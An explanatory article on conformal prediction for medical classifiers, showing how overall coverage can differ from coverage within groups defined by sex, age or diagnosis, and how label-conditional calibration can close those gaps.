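# Coverage of conformal prediction within patient groups: sex, age and disease diagnosis

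## How a classifier's scores become a set of possible diagnoses

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an error rate to a predictive model's output. In medical diagnosis, the model is usually a classifier, a program that takes in a patient's data and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Conformal prediction turns those probabilities into a set of diagnoses for each patient, sized so that the sets contain the true diagnosis for a chosen share of patients, often 90%. That share is an average over all patients, so it may differ between women and men, or between younger and older patients.

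Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people now use because it requires training the classifier only once. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the history and the proofs. Each case consists of an object and a label, terms that come from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012). For a patient, the object is everything the clinic knows before the diagnosis, including sex and age, and the label is the diagnosis. Here there are usually just two labels, "disease" and "healthy".

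### From probabilities to a threshold

Split conformal prediction needs two separate batches of patients with known diagnoses. Developers train the classifier on one batch and keep the other, the calibration set, out of training. A classifier tends to fit its training patients better than new ones, so a threshold taken from the training patients would probably be too low for new patients.

Each calibration patient then gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the patient's true label. If the classifier put 95% on "disease", the score is 0.05 for a patient who has the disease and 0.95 for a patient who is healthy. High scores mark the cases that the classifier got badly wrong. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) use this score in the opening example of *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, and *Uncertainty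 aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian diagnosis, adopts it unchanged. The guarantee below also holds for other scores.

Next comes the threshold. Write $\alpha$ for the error level, the share of patients whose true label may be missing from the set (10% for 90% coverage), and $n$ for the number of calibration patients. Sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position

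$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call that score $\hat q$. For a new patient with object $x$, compute the score that each label would have if it were the true one, and keep every label whose score is at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat p_y(x) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

Here $\hat p_y(x)$ is the classifier's probability for label $y$, and $C(x)$ is the prediction set.

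### An example with 19 calibration patients

With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, the position is $\lceil 20 \times 0.9 \rceil = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the sorted scores are

0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13, 0.15, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.36, 0.44, 0.53, 0.62, 0.81.

The 18th is 0.62. A label therefore enters the set whenever the classifier gives it a probability of at least 38%.

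Two new patients arrive. The classifier puts 93% on "disease" for the first and 45% for the second.

| New patient | Label | Probability | Score | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | disease | 0.93 | 0.07 | 15/20 = 0.75 | yes |
| First | healthy | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1/20 = 0.05 | no |
| Second | disease | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3/20 = 0.15 | yes |
| Second | healthy | 0.55 | 0.45 | 4/20 = 0.20 | yes |

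The first patient's set is {disease} and the second's is {disease, healthy}. With an ordinary 50% cut-off, the same classifier would have given the second patient only the label "healthy".

The p-value column gives an equivalent way of running the procedure, and many formulas in the literature use it. For a candidate label $y$ with score $s_y$, and calibration scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$,

$$p_y = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : S_i \ge s_y \,\}}{n+1}.$$

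This is the share of patients, counting the new one, whose score is at least as high as the candidate's. A small value means that almost no calibration patient's true label fitted as poorly as this label would. The rule is to keep the label if $p_y > \alpha$, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it always yields the same set as the threshold. (In Vovk's version high scores mean a typical case, so the inequality inside the count points the other way.)

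P-values are not probabilities of having the disease, so they need not add up to 1. The second patient's add up to 0.35. The rule keeps only labels whose p-value is strictly greater than the error level, which matters when there are few calibration patients. In this example, a label with a score of 0.70 would have a p-value of exactly 0.10, so the rule would drop it. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a multiple sclerosis study, describes keeping labels whose p-value is greater than *or equal to* the error level. With 19 calibration patients and a 10% error level, that would raise the threshold to the 19th score and the coverage from 90% to 95%.

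### Why the rate holds for any classifier

The guarantee reads

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1 - \alpha ,$$

where $X_{n+1}$ and $Y_{n+1}$ are the new patient's object and true label. This is overall coverage, which the literature calls marginal coverage. Nothing in it depends on the classifier being good, and nothing depends on the shape of the data. The one assumption is exchangeability: every order in which the calibration patients and the new patient could have turned up is equally likely. Independent random draws from one population satisfy it, and so does drawing names without replacement from a finite register. In practice it means that the new patient is no different in kind from the calibration patients and merely happened to come last.

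The new patient's score for the true diagnosis and the 19 calibration scores make 20 scores in total. By exchangeability, and assuming no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. If it is among the 18 smallest, at most 17 calibration scores lie below it, so it cannot exceed the 18th smallest calibration score and the set includes the true diagnosis. If it is one of the two largest, at least 18 calibration scores lie below it and the set misses the true diagnosis. The chance of coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%. Nobody needs to know the true diagnosis to build the set, because the procedure tries every label, including the true one.

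When scores never tie, the coverage is exactly $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil/(n+1)$, which is at most $1/(n+1)$ above the target. Ties can only raise the coverage. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the whole argument in a few lines, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain it in words in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*.

The argument also explains the $n+1$ in the formula. With 10 calibration patients, a new patient's score falls at or below the 9th smallest calibration score only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time, even though 9 is 90% of 10. The formula uses the 10th smallest score instead, which gives 10/11, or 91%. With 8 or fewer calibration patients, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so by convention the threshold is set to infinity and every patient gets both labels.

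A classifier can meet the coverage guarantee without being useful. If it answers 50% for every patient, every score is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and every set contains both labels, so coverage is 100% but the sets don't narrow the diagnosis. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) describes two ways to reach 90% coverage on a two-label problem. In the first, 80% of patients get a correct single label, 10% get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label. In the second, 90% get both labels and 10% get a wrong single label. Both meet a 90% coverage guarantee, although only the first gives any patient a correct single label.

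Hospitals, however, can easily fail to meet the requirement of exchangeability. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated tumour classifiers on tissue slides from three clinics. Coverage held on further slides from those clinics but failed on slides from two others, until they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics. It also failed when they changed only the proportion of tumour images in the test data. Coverage fell much further in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease. When the researchers moved their models from one patient dataset to another, coverage was between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave a single label to at least 99% of the new patients, so around three quarters of those patients got a wrong label with no indication of uncertainty.

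### Empty, single-label and two-label sets

With two possible diagnoses, a prediction set can contain one label, both, or neither. A set with one label looks like an ordinary diagnosis. A set with both means the classifier could not rule out either diagnosis at the chosen error level. The usual response is deferral, either passing the patient to a clinician or ordering another test. *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) suggests retesting when the set contains both labels.

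An empty set means that neither label reaches the standard that the true labels of most calibration patients met, not that the patient is neither sick nor healthy. If a better classifier had produced an 18th smallest score of 0.30 in the example above, a label would have needed a probability of at least 70% to be included. A patient with probabilities of 45% and 55% for the two labels would then have had an empty set.

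A patient's two scores always add up to one, so a single threshold for all patients can produce empty sets or two-label sets, but not both. If the threshold is 0.5 or more, at least one label is always included, so no set is empty. If it is below 0.5, the two labels can never both be included, so no set has two labels. Some developers remove empty sets by hand. The Parkinsonian study fills them with the most probable label, which can only raise coverage because an empty set always misses the true diagnosis. *Studying and mitigating the effects of data drifts on ML model performance* notes that a two-label set never misses it.

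How often a clinician would see two labels depends on the classifier and the error level. In the tuberculosis study, about a third of cases got both labels at 90% coverage, and about half did at 95%. Predicting preterm birth from electrical recordings of the uterus seems to be much harder. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), which calibrated each outcome separately, reports coverage close to 90%, but 72.7% of the sets contained both labels. The two systems would look about equally good on coverage alone.

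### What the 90% averages over

The probability in the guarantee runs over the draw of the calibration set as well as over the new patient. A hospital, however, calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for months. Its actual coverage during that time is a fixed number, and luck decides whether that number lies above or below 90%. For scores without ties, Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of this number, which Vovk derived:

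$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor .$$

With 1,000 calibration patients and a target of 90%, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. With only the 19 patients in the example, about one calibration in five would give coverage below 85%, and about one in twelve would give coverage below 80%.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) repeatedly calibrated the same classifier of colon tissue images, using small calibration sets. With 10 images per set, average coverage was above 90%, as the theory promises, but 19% of the calibrations covered less than 85% of the test images. This shortfall disappeared at 200 images per set. They object that people correctly cite the guarantee as valid for calibration sets of any size, but wrongly conclude that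 size does not matter.

The average over patients is easier to misread. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) describe a patient whose set at the 95% level is {B, D} and take this to mean that he has disease B or D with 95% probability. The guarantee does not support that, because 95% is a rate over many patients and the probability can differ for a particular set. In a two-label problem, for example, a set with both labels always contains the true label and an empty set never does. Hullman and colleagues object for this reason to papers that advertise split conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized" uncertainty.

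The ranking argument determines how many patients' sets will miss the true diagnosis on average, but not which patients will be affected. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the sets always contain the true label for A and never for B, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Real gaps are smaller. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening model for past heart attacks that was calibrated to 90% coverage on a large American health survey. Its coverage was 86% for men and 82% for people over 60.

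## What it means for coverage to hold within a group

The 82% coverage among people over 60 is consistent with the 90% guarantee, because a claim about that group involves a different probability and needs its own proof. Researchers use "coverage" for at least five such probabilities, and it is easy to prove a statement about one and then quote it as if it were about another.

### Five kinds of coverage

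The symbols $X$, $Y$ and $C(X)$ have the same meanings as before, but without subscripts. Let $G$ be a group defined by features, such as women or people over 60, and let $D$ be the calibration set. Each kind of coverage requires the probability in its row to be at least $1-\alpha$.

| Kind of coverage | Probability | Patients it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | $P(Y \in C(X))$ | everyone |
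| Group | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G)$ | everyone in the group, sick or healthy |
| Exact object-conditional | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x)$ for almost every $x$ | patients with identical features |
| Label-conditional | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid Y = y)$ for each $y$ | everyone with the same diagnosis |
| Given the calibration set | $P(Y \in C(X) \mid D)$ | everyone who arrives after one particular calibration |

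The words "almost every" allow exceptions at feature values whose total probability is zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the third kind test-conditional coverage, but many papers just call it conditional coverage.

In 2012, Vovk classified these notions by which of three things they hold fixed: the training set (which in his usage includes the calibration set), the object and the label. Holding none of them fixed gives overall coverage, and the other seven combinations give stronger requirements. The strongest fixes all three. Unless the method makes random choices, the prediction set for a given patient then either contains the diagnosis or does not, so meeting this requirement would mean never missing a diagnosis.

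If coverage is at least 90% at every value of the features, it is at least 90% in every group, because a group's coverage is an average over its members. Likewise, if every patient belongs to exactly one group and coverage is at least 90% in each group, it is at least 90% overall. Neither implication holds in reverse, so group coverage is a stronger requirement than overall coverage and a weaker one than exact object-conditional coverage. Vovk handles group coverage by sorting cases into categories that can depend on the object, the label or both, such as "women", "the sick" and "sick women".

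Coverage given the calibration set, which follows the Beta distribution described earlier, is the only stronger kind of coverage that ordinary split conformal prediction provides without modification, at least approximately. For example, with 999 calibration cases and an error level of 5%, Vovk's bound implies that the actual error rate is at most about 6.7% in at least 99 of 100 calibrations. More calibration patients would narrow the spread between calibrations, but would not bring the rates for women and men closer together.

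### How far a group can fall below the overall rate

Vovk gives the example of a predictor whose error rate is 5% overall but 10% for men and 0% for women. He remarks that both groups could be unhappy with calling 5% the probability of error. For men, the predictor is wrong twice as often as that figure suggests. For women, the prediction sets always contain the true label but are probably larger than they need to be, which in a clinic would mean unnecessary deferrals.

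If men are half of the patients, 10% is also the worst that an overall rate of 5% allows. Suppose a group makes up a share $\delta$ of all patients. Errors in the group are part of all errors, so

$$\alpha \;\ge\; P(\text{miss}) \;\ge\; \delta \cdot P(\text{miss} \mid X \in G), \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad P(\text{miss} \mid X \in G) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{\delta} .$$

Overall coverage gives the least protection to the smallest groups. If prediction sets contain the true outcome for 95% of all patients, they can miss it for up to 20% of a group that makes up a quarter of the patients, and for everyone in a group that makes up a twentieth or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions about a blood pressure drug could be right for 95% of patients but never for anyone under 25.

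### Why covering women and covering the sick are separate requirements

Group coverage and label-conditional coverage both divide patients up, but neither implies the other. The table shows three imaginary systems with a coverage target of 90%, applied to 1,000 women and 1,000 men. Each group has 100 sick and 900 healthy patients. The first four columns of figures count the patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis.

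| System | Sick women (of 100) | Healthy women (of 900) | Sick men (of 100) | Healthy men (of 900) | Women | Men | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 90% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 80 | 720 | 100 | 900 | 80% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| C | 80 | 820 | 100 | 800 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

System A has the required coverage for women and for men, but its prediction sets leave out "disease" for every sick patient. A program that answers "healthy" for everyone, without looking at any data, would produce the same figures. System B covers sick and healthy patients equally well, but only because higher coverage for men offsets lower coverage for women. System C has the required coverage both by sex and by diagnosis, yet a fifth of sick women still get a set without "disease" in it. Detecting this requires measuring coverage for sick women separately.

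For a diagnostic test, label-conditional coverage is closer than group coverage to what clinicians already measure. Vovk describes it as a way to control the counterparts of the false positive and false negative rates. Coverage of 90% among the sick means that the prediction set leaves out "disease" for at most one sick patient in ten. Group coverage averages the two error rates, weighted by how common the disease is in the group.

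### Vovk's experiment with spam

Vovk measured gaps of both kinds in one experiment on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 messages, each either spam or genuine email. The data are not medical, but the set-up has the same form as a diagnosis with two labels. He trained a classifier built from decision trees on 2,602 messages, computed one threshold from 999 others at an error level of 5%, and tested on the remaining 1,000. He repeated this 100 times with different random splits. To get two kinds of object, he divided the messages by the share of their characters that were dollar signs.

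| Test messages | Average error rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.08% | 1.00% |
| Few dollar signs | 5.76% | 1.24% |
| Many dollar signs | 2.96% | 1.02% |
| Genuine email | 3.35% | 0.92% |
| Spam | 7.74% | 1.64% |

The overall error rate was almost exactly on target, but messages with few dollar signs had nearly twice the error rate of messages with many, and spam had more than twice the error rate of genuine email. When Vovk computed a separate threshold for each label, the average error rates became 4.97% for genuine email and 4.82% for spam.

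The two gaps also seem to point in opposite directions, which Vovk calls somewhat counter-intuitive. Genuine email had the lower error rate, yet messages with few dollar signs, which look like genuine email, had the higher one. This is probably because spam without dollar signs is the hardest to recognise, so many of the errors fall there. Someone who knew only the error rates by label could easily have guessed wrong about which kind of message had more errors.

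A hospital would see only one such run. In one of Vovk's runs, the error rate was 7.91% for emails with few dollar signs and 4.12% for emails with many. In another, the rates were 4.34% and 3.75%, a gap that looks too small to worry about.

### Why no useful method covers every single value of the features

A patient would rather know the coverage rate for people exactly like her than the rate for women. Exact object-conditional coverage would give her that rate, but ordinary coverage can be far from it. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider a feature and a numerical outcome that are independent, each following the standard bell curve. The smallest region that contains 90% of all pairs is a disc around the average. When this disc is used for prediction, a patient with an average feature value gets an interval that contains her outcome 96.8% of the time.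 The 3.2% of patients whose feature value lies outside the disc get an empty prediction set, which is always wrong. The feature carries no information about the outcome here, so a method could have given everyone the same interval and covered everyone at 90%.

One might hope to repair this by requiring 90% at every feature value. Lei and Wasserman proved that this fails when the outcome is a number, and Vovk extended the result to diagnoses. Suppose a method has exact object-conditional coverage of $1-\alpha$ whatever the population. Then in any population, for every label $y$ and almost every feature value $x$ that has probability zero on its own,

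$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) \ge 1-\alpha ,$$

where the probability runs over the data that the method learns from. At 90%, each label must be in the set at least 90% of the time, including the wrong ones. With two diagnoses the sets then contain at least 1.8 labels on average. A method that ignores the patient altogether, and gives both labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise, meets the requirement too, and its sets also average 1.8 labels. So no method that meets the requirement can have smaller sets on average than one that looks at nothing. When the outcome is a number, the intervals become infinitely long.

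The proof changes a part of the population that is too small to detect in the data. Suppose a method learns from 1,000 patients and includes "disease" in its prediction set at most 80% of the time for patients in some region of feature values.

1. No single value has positive probability, so one can cut the region down until a random patient falls in it with a probability of, for example, one in a million. The chance that any of the 1,000 patients falls in it is then at most 0.1%.
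2. Now imagine a second population, identical to the first except that everybody in this small region has the disease. At least 99.9% of the time, samples of 1,000 patients from the two populations contain nobody from the region and can be exactly the same.
3. The method therefore behaves almost identically in the second population, and includes "disease" for patients in the region at most 80.1% of the time.
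4. In the second population those patients are all sick, so their coverage is at most 80.1%. But the method was supposed to reach 90% at almost every feature value in every population, including this one.

The same argument works for "healthy", and for any figure below 90% in place of the 80%.

The second population is medically unrealistic, since everyone in one tiny group is sick while people with nearly the same features are not. The theorem relies on such cases because a guarantee without assumptions has to hold for them too. Assumptions that rule them out allow stronger guarantees. Lei and Wasserman show that if the outcome changes smoothly with the features, their method comes arbitrarily close to exact coverage as the data grow. Vovk also points to earlier work that achieves exact coverage with a finite sample, assuming a linear model with normally distributed errors. These guarantees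 depend on assumptions that a hospital would find hard to check for a new disease or scanner.

### Why the theorem does not apply to women over 60

The first step of the proof needs a region that can be shrunk until it contains no patient in the data. Suppose women over 60 are 20% of a clinic's patients. A sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them, so the data would look visibly different if all women over 60 were sick. Group coverage is also an average over all these women, so a subgroup of one in a million patients can hardly change it. Lei and Wasserman briefly remark that repeated observations are available because membership in the group has positive probability. A threshold computed only from the women over 60 gives them 90% coverage, by the same ranking argument that works for all patients.

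The theorem also doesn't apply to many narrower descriptions. If a clinic records age in whole years, "woman aged 62" has positive probability. In practice, though, the number of patients with known diagnoses limits how narrow the groups can be. Two sexes, 80 ages and ten yes-or-no symptoms make $2 \times 80 \times 2^{10} = 163{,}840$ possible profiles, and most of them would have no calibration patient, let alone the nine that a useful 90% threshold needs.

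A coverage guarantee for a group is still an average over the patients in that group. Coverage of 90% among women over 60 could be 95% for the youngest two thirds and 80% for the oldest third.

### Covering every large group at once

Someone who does not want to choose the groups might ask for coverage in all of them, provided they are not too small. This is the compromise that Barber and colleagues examine:

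$$P\big(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad\text{for every group } G \text{ with } P(X \in G) \ge \delta .$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, every group that makes up at least a tenth of the patients would have 95% coverage, including groups nobody has thought of.

An easy way to achieve this is to run the ordinary method at an error level of $\alpha\delta$, because a group with share $\delta$ can have an error rate of at most $1/\delta$ times the overall rate. In the example, that level is 0.5%, so the method aims for 99.5% overall coverage instead of 95%. The threshold then needs at least 199 calibration patients before it can exclude any labels, compared with 19 at 95%. Even with thousands of patients, the threshold has to accommodate all but the most extreme 0.5% of scores, so with most classifiers many more patients would get both labels.

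Barber and colleagues proved that nothing essentially better exists when no single feature value has positive probability. Their theorem concerns numerical outcomes and measures the cost in the length of the intervals. Let $L(1-a)$ be the shortest average length that anyone could achieve at overall coverage $1-a$ with full knowledge of the population. Then any method that meets the requirement has an average length of at least

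$$\inf_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\, L(1-c\alpha\delta) .$$

At $c = 1$ this is the length of the 99.5% intervals in the example. Smaller values of $c$ describe a variant that gives a few randomly chosen patients an empty set and everyone else an even longer interval. The requirement makes the intervals so long because "every group" includes collections of feature values that have nothing in common except that the sets fail there. No clinician would name such a group, but a finite sample cannot rule out that one exists.

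Fixing the groups in advance avoids this problem. Barber and colleagues give the example of men under 25, men aged 25 to 35, and so on, and argue that a patient cares about people similar to him, not arbitrary collections of strangers. They also measure how rich a list of groups can be before the problem returns, using the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how many points a family of sets can separate in every possible way. All the groups that can be formed by putting a cut-off on a weighted sum of $d$ features together have dimension $d+1$. For a slightly stronger form of the requirement, the impossibility returns once the dimension reaches $2n+2$. With $n = 1{,}000$ patients, that takes 2,001 features, which is plausible for genetic data. A list of groups by sex and age band has a dimension far below this threshold.

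Later research has not removed either obstacle. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites both results as fundamental limits and proposes another target between overall and exact coverage.

### Is the uncertainty individual?

Medical papers nevertheless often present conformal prediction as a way to measure uncertainty for each patient. The best-known example is the *Nature Medicine* commentary *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023). Banerji and colleagues argue that developers tune medical AI for accuracy across a population, although patients differ. For instance, women having a heart attack present differently from men. A tool that is accurate on average therefore cannot reliably tell a patient how certain its prediction is for them. They propose using conformal prediction,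 which they write turns a rough notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

The first misconception that Jessica Hullman and colleagues list in *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) is that conformal prediction guarantees coverage for the individual patient. They argue that people infer this guarantee because the method uses the patient's own data to build the prediction set. That guarantee would require exact object-conditional coverage, which is impossible without assumptions. They compare the mistake to the common one of applying the 95% of a confidence interval to a single computed interval. Banerji and colleagues cite Vovk's 2012 paper as a source for tools that produce personalised uncertainty, although it also contains the impossibility theorem for diagnoses.

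Hullman is right about the guarantee, but the commentary has a point about the sets themselves. Two patients with different scans can get different sets, and a set with both labels identifies a patient whose case the classifier could not settle at the chosen error level. A plain accuracy figure does not identify such patients. A reader of Hullman's post suggested that conformal prediction expresses uncertainty about individual cases without quantifying it. Hullman replied that it is fine to say a case cannot be classified at the chosen level, as long as nobody takes this for the probability that the particular patient has the disease. She also warns against dismissing all conformal methods because the simplest one guarantees only average coverage, since other versions give guarantees for groups and for labels.

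*Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025) has sixteen authors, including the four who wrote the commentary and have since moved to much the same position. The paper says that the sets are specific to each individual but that the guarantee is "only marginal", and that coverage is more likely to fall short for kinds of patients who are rare in the calibration data. It says that truly personalised uncertainty needs a guarantee conditional on the individual, which it lists as an unsolved challenge. It says a standard solution exists for the special case of equal coverage across a few separate groups, such as age groups.

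Even exact object-conditional coverage would be a rate among all patients with the same recorded features, some with the disease and some without it. Any coverage figure a doctor quotes therefore describes a group of patients rather than one person, and the practical choice is how narrow to make the group. For a woman of 67, a hospital that has calibrated for women over 60 can say that its prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for about 90% of women in that age group.

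## Why one threshold covers groups unequally when prevalence differs

When a hospital applies one threshold to all patients, coverage can differ between women and men even if the classifier recognises the disease equally well in both. This happens if the disease is more common in one sex and the threshold covers healthy and sick patients at different rates.

### Group coverage as a weighted average

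Every group defined by features contains some healthy and some sick patients. Write $\pi_G$ for the prevalence in group $G$, the share of its members who have the disease. Splitting the group's coverage by diagnosis gives

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid G) = (1-\pi_G)\, P(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{healthy}, G) + \pi_G\, P(Y \in C(X) \mid \text{sick}, G).$$

This is the law of total probability, so it holds for any classifier and any way of choosing the threshold.

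Suppose that pooled calibration covers 95% of healthy patients and 50% of sick patients of both sexes. The disease affects 2% of women and 20% of men, and the clinic sees equal numbers of women and men.

$$\text{Women: } 0.98 \times 95\% + 0.02 \times 50\% = 94.1\%$$

$$\text{Men: } 0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 50\% = 86.0\%$$

Overall coverage is about 90%, as guaranteed. The coverage gap between the sexes is the difference in prevalence times the difference between the two label-conditional coverage rates, or $18\% \times 45\% = 8.1$ percentage points. If the sick and the healthy had the same coverage, the difference in prevalence would not create a gap. If the sick had the higher coverage, men would have higher coverage than women.

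The system covers sick women no better than sick men, even though its overall coverage is higher for women. Among 1,000 women, 20 are sick, and 10 of those get a prediction set that omits "disease". The women's 94.1% coverage comes almost entirely from the 980 who are healthy.

The prevalence of real diseases differs this much between groups. *Osteoporosis or Low Bone Mass in Older Adults* (US National Center for Health Statistics, 2021) reports osteoporosis in 19.6% of women and 4.4% of men aged 50 and over. *2023 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (Alzheimer's Association) puts Alzheimer's dementia at about 5% of Americans aged 65 to 74 and about a third of those aged 85 and over. If coverage is again 95% among people without the disease and 50% among people with it, overall coverage for osteoporosis would be 86% in women and 93% in men. For Alzheimer's, it would be 93% in the younger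 group and 80% in the older one.

### Why the rarer diagnosis usually has lower coverage

The example assumed that coverage is much lower for sick patients than for healthy ones. This is common with pooled calibration and a rare disease, because a classifier trained mostly on healthy patients gives a low probability of disease unless the evidence is strong. Most healthy patients show little such evidence, so their scores are close to zero. A sick patient with ambiguous findings also gets a low probability of disease, but her score is high because disease is her true label. Nearly all calibration patients are healthy, so the pooled threshold is low, and many sick patients have scores above it.

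Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, rearrange the weighted average to show how much the rare label loses. Let $c$ stand for the coverage of a label and $\pi$ for its share of all cases. If overall coverage is exactly on target,

$$(1-\alpha) - c_{\text{rare}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{common}}}{\pi_{\text{rare}}}\,\big(c_{\text{common}} - (1-\alpha)\big).$$

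In the example, 89% of patients are healthy and 11% are sick, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Coverage for healthy patients is 5 points above the target, so coverage for sick patients is about eight times as far below it, or 40 points. As with very small groups, a label whose share of patients is below the error level can have zero coverage without breaking the overall guarantee.

They measured the effect on four public datasets of chemical compounds labelled with properties such as toxicity. The target coverage was 90%, and the figures are averages over ten random splits.

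| Share of the rarer label | Its coverage, pooled calibration | Its coverage, one threshold per label | Average number of labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 1.23 → 1.23 |
| 23% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 1.05 → 1.26 |
| 16% | 38.9% | 89.4% | 1.12 → 1.49 |
| 8% | 4.2% | 94.6% | 0.99 → 1.75 |

In the second dataset, coverage was 98.1% for the common label and 90.2% overall, so the failure was not visible in the overall figure. The formula for the size of the failure requires the common label's coverage, which Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov had to measure, so they overstate its reach when they write that it uses only quantities known before training. Once that coverage is measured, the size of the failure can be calculated directly. Coverage also depends on the classifier. On this dataset, a model pretrained on millions of molecules raised the rare label's coverage to 72.4%,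 still well below 90%.

Medical data show the same pattern. Mehrtens and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish seven skin conditions and calibrated them on 500 images. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target for nevi, the ordinary moles that are frequent in such data, and below it for every other class, including melanoma. A clinician would want higher coverage for melanoma than for moles. Unlike the score used so far, theirs adds up the classifier's probabilities from the most likely label down to the true one, which tends to produce larger sets. When Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov tried a score of this kind, the rare label's coverage was 74.6%, so changing the score reduced the problem but did not remove it.

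*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) reports a larger benchmark of 15 datasets with a rare label, three of them medical (malignant breast lesions, thyroid disease and early readmission to hospital). Pooled calibration covered the rare label 30.5% of the time on average, against a target of 90%.

However, the rare label does not have to account for all the errors. In the American health survey that Bin Tareaf and colleagues used, 5.68% of respondents reported a past heart attack, and the prediction sets missed the recorded answer for about 10% of all respondents. Even if the sets had missed every heart attack, people without one would have made up more than 40% of the errors. The researchers gave the rare outcome extra weight when training most of their classifiers. This raises everyone's predicted risk, so it probably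 caused many of the errors among people without a heart attack.

### A separate threshold for each diagnosis

If the trouble comes from mixing sick and healthy patients in one calibration, an obvious remedy is to separate them. Label-conditional calibration computes one threshold from the sick calibration patients and another from the healthy ones. For a new patient, it compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold:

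$$C(x) = \{\, y : 1 - \hat p_y(x) \le \hat q_y \,\}.$$

If the patient is sick, her score for "disease" is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of the sick calibration patients. By the ranking argument, coverage is then at least 90% among sick patients, and likewise among healthy patients.

Whether this also closes the gap between women and men depends on one further condition. Let $S$ be a patient's score for the true diagnosis. The condition is that, for each diagnosis $y$, these scores have the same distribution in every group:

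$$P(S \le q \mid Y = y, G) = P(S \le q \mid Y = y) \quad \text{for every } q.$$

Women and men with the same disease status then have the same coverage. That coverage is at least 90% for both sick and healthy patients, so each sex's overall coverage, a weighted average of the two rates, is also at least 90% whatever the prevalence. In the example, coverage for both sexes would move to about 90%, and the hospital would not need to record sex.

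Statisticians call this label shift, which means that diagnoses become more or less frequent but patients with a given diagnosis look the same as before. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, consider this a reasonable assumption where diseases cause symptoms, and give a pandemic as an example of changing frequencies. A clinic's female patients can be thought of as a population in which the disease has become rarer. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that label-conditional coverage implies coverage under any label shift, so one calibration works for every group in which patients with a given diagnosis look the same as in the whole population.

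*Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) compares pooled calibration with calibration by class on animal pictures. The calibration set was 10% birds, 30% cats and 60% dogs, while each test batch had two birds, three cats and no dogs. Pooled calibration could miss the target coverage by a wide margin, while calibration by class met it.

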